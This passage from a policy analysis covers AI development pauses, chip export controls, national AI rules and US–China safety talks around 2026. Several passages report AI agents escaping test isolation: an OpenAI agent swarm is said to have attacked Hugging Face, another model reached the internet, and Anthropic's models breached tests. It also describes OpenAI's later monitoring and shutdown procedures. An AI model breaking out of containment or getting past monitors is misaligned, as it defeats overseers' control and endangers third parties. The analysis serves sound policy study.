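| OpenAI paused training again, 20 September | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and then Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access (30 September) |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, 28 September | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
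| Anthropic delayed its next models, 30 November | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined Anthropic in agreeing dates for the Accord (3 December) |

A model launch followed soon after almost every pause, but this is very weak evidence that the pauses caused the launches, because companies plan launches months ahead and start training even earlier. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and before OpenAI had made the pause public, so the release is very unlikely to have been a response.

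Launches were also so frequent that some would have followed any date, whether or not anyone had paused. Between 10 August and 30 September, the leading American and Chinese developers released or announced at least ten notable models, an average of nearly three every two weeks.

It is just as hard to show that restraint spread from one company to another. Anthropic's August pause came after OpenAI's, but both companies had recently found that their models had broken out of tests. They may have been reacting to the same kind of accident rather than to each other.

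Better evidence would come from records of what companies changed after learning of a rival's pause, such as a launch they brought forward or chips they moved from safety work to training. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. If those records ever become public, they might show what the companies were thinking.

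### Trust in isolation and in written policies

The accidents of 2026 are better evidence about complacency than about racing, because OpenAI has described its own mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack had made it realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills that could also work for long periods without direction might get past isolation and monitoring. But it treated such long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to undermine safeguards, as subjects for further research and set no separate thresholds for them. It also gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous testing. Fifteen months later, a swarm of its agents did roughly what the framework had described.

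Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own. If Anthropic looked only because of a competitor's accident, nobody there had properly checked the isolation of those tests for about three months. Still, it did look, and it published what it found. One company's failure can make its rivals more careful, provided they hear about it.

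Either complacency or competitive pressure could explain why a company doesn't test its isolation. It may believe the isolation is sound and see no reason to test it, or it may have doubts but be unable to spare the time. OpenAI's remark about its assumptions suggests misplaced belief. But OpenAI also said that meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays, which give a company in a race good reason to postpone such work.

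Failure made OpenAI more careful. It now monitors far more of its models' tool use, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

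But these changes were not enough, and another model reached the internet less than five weeks after OpenAI announced them. The company waited until after this second failure to have agents attack its defences. It did this before resuming training, and the agents found more holes. Anthropic's delay in November is more encouraging because, by Amodei's account, no accident prompted it.

In late July, OpenAI made a change that seems to point the other way. It disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed its models for the most extreme dangers, the Financial Times reported. According to the Russian article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which summarises that report, other teams took over the work and the framework stayed in force. Spreading the work might make more people responsible for safety, or it might leave nobody clearly in charge. OpenAI may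 also have planned the change before the attack, so the timing proves little, as with a product launch.

All this happened without any limit on AGI. The companies relied on closed test environments and policies they had written themselves, which are features of managed competition, so their experience cannot show that a ban would make governments complacent. But it shows that even experts who constantly talk about catastrophe can rely on a safeguard that nobody has tested hard enough. Treaty inspectors could easily do the same.

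### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat". His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had some of the best models in the world and was about to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. Audit teams and board committees also have fixed costs that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily cover but a small one might not be able to afford.

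So far, though, restraint has mainly set back the leaders. OpenAI lost weeks of training and shelved a product, and Anthropic has postponed its next generation of models. The Accord's controls do not seem to apply to the wider industry, so they create no barrier for newcomers. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too, since a company that is behind may fear that new rules will keep it there.

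Motives are hard to prove, but a proposal's terms show whom it would help. A rule that held every company to the same rate of progress would help the leader by preserving the current ranking. A rule that took effect at a fixed level of capability would stop the leader first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's possible waiting period before using a powerful new model to build its successor is closer to the second kind, because it would affect the most advanced companies first, but his proposed restrictions on chip sales to China clearly protect a lead.

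EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish proposals on the speed of AI research itself, alongside rules for releasing dangerous models. If those proposals would restrict Anthropic before they affected its smaller competitors, the suspicion that it wants protection from competition would be much harder to defend.

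## Export controls, national rules and US–China talks

Amodei wants tighter restrictions on chip sales to China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. The United States has restricted those sales since 2022, long enough to see how China reacts to a policy meant to keep it behind.

### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the new rules, officials then banned those too, and the pattern continued:

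| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines | Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Barred the A800 and H800 | Nvidia made the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted the special memory that AI chips need | Chinese firms used up stockpiles and worked on their own memory |
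| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again that summer for a 15% share of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Announced licensed sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share | Chinese companies ordered few |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | China's foreign and commerce ministries objected |

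The latest rule addresses a gap that let Chinese companies use chips they could not import by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The rule also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China may buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

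### Less computing power, and more effort to replace it

Some of the best evidence that the controls worked comes from Chinese developers. In the technical report for V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than the leading American ones because it was trained with less computation. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. Developers may blame a chip shortage for faults that have other causes, but outside figures also suggest a shortage. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer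 of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was making millions.

There is also good evidence that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first rule. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, which worked very well but left about 15% fewer units for the main calculation. Huawei's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but it sells a system that links 384 of its own chips. That system outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip system of early 2025 but, by outside estimates, used about four times as much electricity.

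Better methods alone do not close the gap, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American companies can apply them on far more chips. A domestic chip industry matters more, since it would eventually free China from the controls. Bessent attributes the "paucity" of H200 orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, and thinks those efforts are probably many years behind. President Trump has conceded that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

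China would have tried to become self-sufficient in chipmaking even without the export controls. Its government was investing heavily in the industry by 2014 and set self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products.

Nobody can say how much of China's lag the export controls caused. The lag did not obviously widen as the controls tightened, but it might have disappeared without them.

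### The price of a lead

Delaying the follower gives the leader more room to be careful, as in Gan's model, but it can also make a limit less attractive to the follower.

In the two-country game with a shared harm of 3 points, equal rivals get 6 points each by holding back together and 3 each by racing. If chip controls have cut China's chance of coming first to one in ten, and a limit on AI would keep it there, holding back is worth only 2.8 points to China (a tenth of 10 plus nine tenths of 2). If Chinese leaders think they can build their own chips and race back to an even chance, racing is worth 3 points, so they would refuse a limit that they would have welcomed as equals.

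If they saw no way around the controls, they would accept even an unequal limit, because a race that left them with a one in ten chance of winning would be worth slightly less than nothing. The controls therefore make China less willing to accept a limit if it expects to get around them, and more willing if it does not. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. China's reluctance to buy H200 chips is consistent with his view.

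The United States could also make second place more attractive by sharing the benefits of AI. If it shared enough to raise the value of coming second from 2 points to 3, the unequal limit would be worth 3.7 points to China and the race only 3.5. This is roughly the logic of Salib's proposal to drop trade restrictions in return for a slowdown.

In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná argues that American restrictions reinforce China's drive for self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. This cycle can escalate even if neither government wants it to. The history of the controls broadly fits his account, although smuggling and Nvidia's redesigned chips also gave American officials reasons to tighten the rules.

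The harms and benefits of the controls also come at different times. The controls have already made China more suspicious of the United States, but the American lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to slow down. So far some companies have done so for a few weeks at a time, and the federal government has not required it.

### Fear of falling behind and the rules at home

Europe has the clearest recent example of a government putting off AI rules. From August 2026 the EU's AI Act was due to impose duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, lending and policing. A law that came into force on 27 July postponed those duties to December 2027. It also gave makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028 to comply.

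Fear of losing ground to the United States and China was part of the reason for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay to protect Europe's competitiveness. Another reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The same law also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, so it tightened some rules while postponing others. The delay has little bearing on AGI, because most of the postponed duties concern how people use AI, and the Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

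US officials openly cite the AI race as a reason for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

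Trump's opposition to regulation has not softened much since the accidents of 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but also that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet Mint relays a Fox News report from the same trip in which Trump said that both he and Xi Jinping, China's president, wanted regulations. The White House Accord is consistent with these mixed statements, since it includes audits but no limit on the speed of development.

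Several states have regulated AI despite the federal position. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. So fear of losing to China did not stop American regulation, although neither law limits how capable a model may be.

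An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI warned that it might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he believed that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

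This is a rare case of an official using the complacency argument to reject an AI safety law. Newsom was predicting how the public would react and had no evidence that anyone had become complacent. A year later he signed the law now in force, which should have worried him more if false confidence had been his main concern, because it also concentrates on the largest developers but requires less of them.

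### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the pattern in Washington the "Regulation Sacrifice". By this he means the belief that a country should give up safety rules because every extra month of speed does more for its security than the rules could. He thinks the belief rests on three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow innovation enough to matter.
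3. The lead brings more security than the missing rules would have provided.

Abiri disputes the first assumption, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. AI is software, and knowledge of how to build it spreads quickly. A country that gives up its rules to move faster may therefore still face the danger long after its lead is gone.

Such small differences in scores make the American lead look more fragile than it has been. American companies have stayed ahead for years, even though Chinese developers soon imitate each new model. A lead they keep renewing might still be valuable, especially if AGI gave the first country to reach it a decisive advantage.

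For the second assumption, Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules. Some economists have argued that well-designed pollution rules prompt firms to find better methods that can repay the cost of complying. A later review found that such rules generally had only small effects on competitiveness. Abiri adds that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that AI companies report that good governance has made their development smoother.

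This is a reasonable defence of audits, incident reports and similar rules, though car factories are an imperfect guide to AI laboratories. It is a much weaker defence of containment. A cap on training is meant to slow development, so its supporters have to argue that the delay is worth it, rather than that there would be no delay.

Abiri's answer to the third assumption therefore matters most for AGI. He argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, could later help more people make biological weapons, and would eventually encourage countries to deploy AGI they cannot control. Each country's attempt to get ahead then leaves all of them less safe, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

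But a country that regulated alone would still be exposed to foreign AI, and Tegmark's national standards have the same weakness. National rules would still reduce the danger from domestic models and from the methods that rivals copy. Someone who fears foreign AI more than domestic accidents could accept this and still want to race.

### Whether strict rules drive developers abroad

OpenAI's warning about California is a version of another common objection, that strict rules simply move development elsewhere. If development moved to a country with weaker rules, the original country would lose both the industry and its influence over safety.

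AI companies have threatened to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the company later opened offices in Paris and Munich. Other companies have delayed products in Europe because of its rules, but delaying a product does not move any research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in California under its new law, but the law requires little of them, so their staying does not show how they would react to a halt.

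To escape an American limit, a company would need to move its staff abroad and find a huge number of chips there. Washington could make the chips very difficult to get, because it already controls where advanced chips may go. According to Global Times, Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. He wants to keep investment at home, but such a rule would also stop companies from avoiding an American limit by moving their computers.

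Restrictions on relocation would do nothing about developers that are already abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot would not have to move to benefit from an American halt, and they could hire researchers who had lost their jobs. Relocation is therefore a smaller problem than the existence of foreign rivals. A common rule would deal with both, if the governments could agree on one.

Chinese companies are also regulated. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules largely concern political content and social stability, but they weaken the claim that any American regulation gives an advantage to an unregulated competitor.

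### The September summit and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The present talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue.

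Holding the talks within trade negotiations lets officials bargain over chips and tariffs as well as safety, which they might need to do to agree on a limit. But a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the exchange of safety warnings.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in public Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Yet the White House then announced two agreements, described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). One set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. The other created a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

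The White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each government would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. The two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be to warrant a warning, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

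An attack like the one on Hugging Face could easily hit a Chinese company next time, and Chinese officials might assume that the American government had ordered it. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. But it would also expose embarrassing failures to a rival, so both governments have a reason to set a high threshold for giving one.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them. He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his remarks did not make clear whether the incident channel was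 working yet.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. China objected to the rule but did not cancel the meeting, so the controls have not prevented talks about shared dangers. However, the dispute over the controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

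The meeting's main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement. This agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear understanding, but VOA found that no written statement included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Both governments could fully keep the agreement without slowing their development of AGI.

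The working-level dialogue was supposed to follow. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as the 27th. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place that day or what it produced. UDN also says the two sides had promised to meet in the last quarter of the year, so a delay into December would not necessarily mean the talks had broken down. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

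### China's view of a slowdown

Chinese leaders talk more readily than Trump about keeping AI under control. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the official account does not mention slowing development, and a government can favour human control without accepting limits on what it builds.

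The harshest Chinese criticism of pacing has come from state media. One newspaper called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", complaining that it would contain China as well as AI. That fairly describes the chip restrictions, but not every slowdown. If American companies paused and nothing else changed, China could catch up more easily. Chinese leaders have more reason to fear a joint limit that preserves the current ranking.

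China's main official objection is to being left out. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned against forming closed blocs to develop and govern AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Amodei's second step, in which democracies agree on common limits first, would create something close to such a bloc.

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI instead, a position another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. These proposals emphasise access to AI for developing countries alongside safety. They would give more countries a say and probably increase China's influence, but they would not cap frontier development.

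The United States is unlikely to agree to this, given Trump's hostility to "globalist" rules. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Trump came close to saying so himself on 20 November, when he said the two countries could work together on safeguards and also that "whoever wins SI wins".

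### Sharing warnings and accepting limits

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI accidents, but not to restrain AI development:

| What the governments would do | Progress |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about serious incidents | Agreed in September, with no published threshold or procedure |
| Compare ways of testing models before release | On Bessent's agenda for the dialogue |
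| Keep people involved in major military operations | A spoken understanding between the presidents, with no published means of checking it |
| Require developers to meet safety duties before release | Abiri proposed this in Caixin as a topic for the talks |
| Limit training, chips or capabilities | No agreement, and no mention of one in either government's accounts of the summits |

An agreement to share warnings is much easier to make because neither country has to give up its place in the race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and promised in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents. Both measures made accidental war less likely, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew about tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

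Warnings could still affect the AI race by changing what each government believes. If Chinese officials learned in detail how American agents had escaped, and American officials learned of similar failures in China, both might decide they had underestimated the shared harm. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. But accident reports wouldn't show whether the other side was holding back, so both governments would still need verification.
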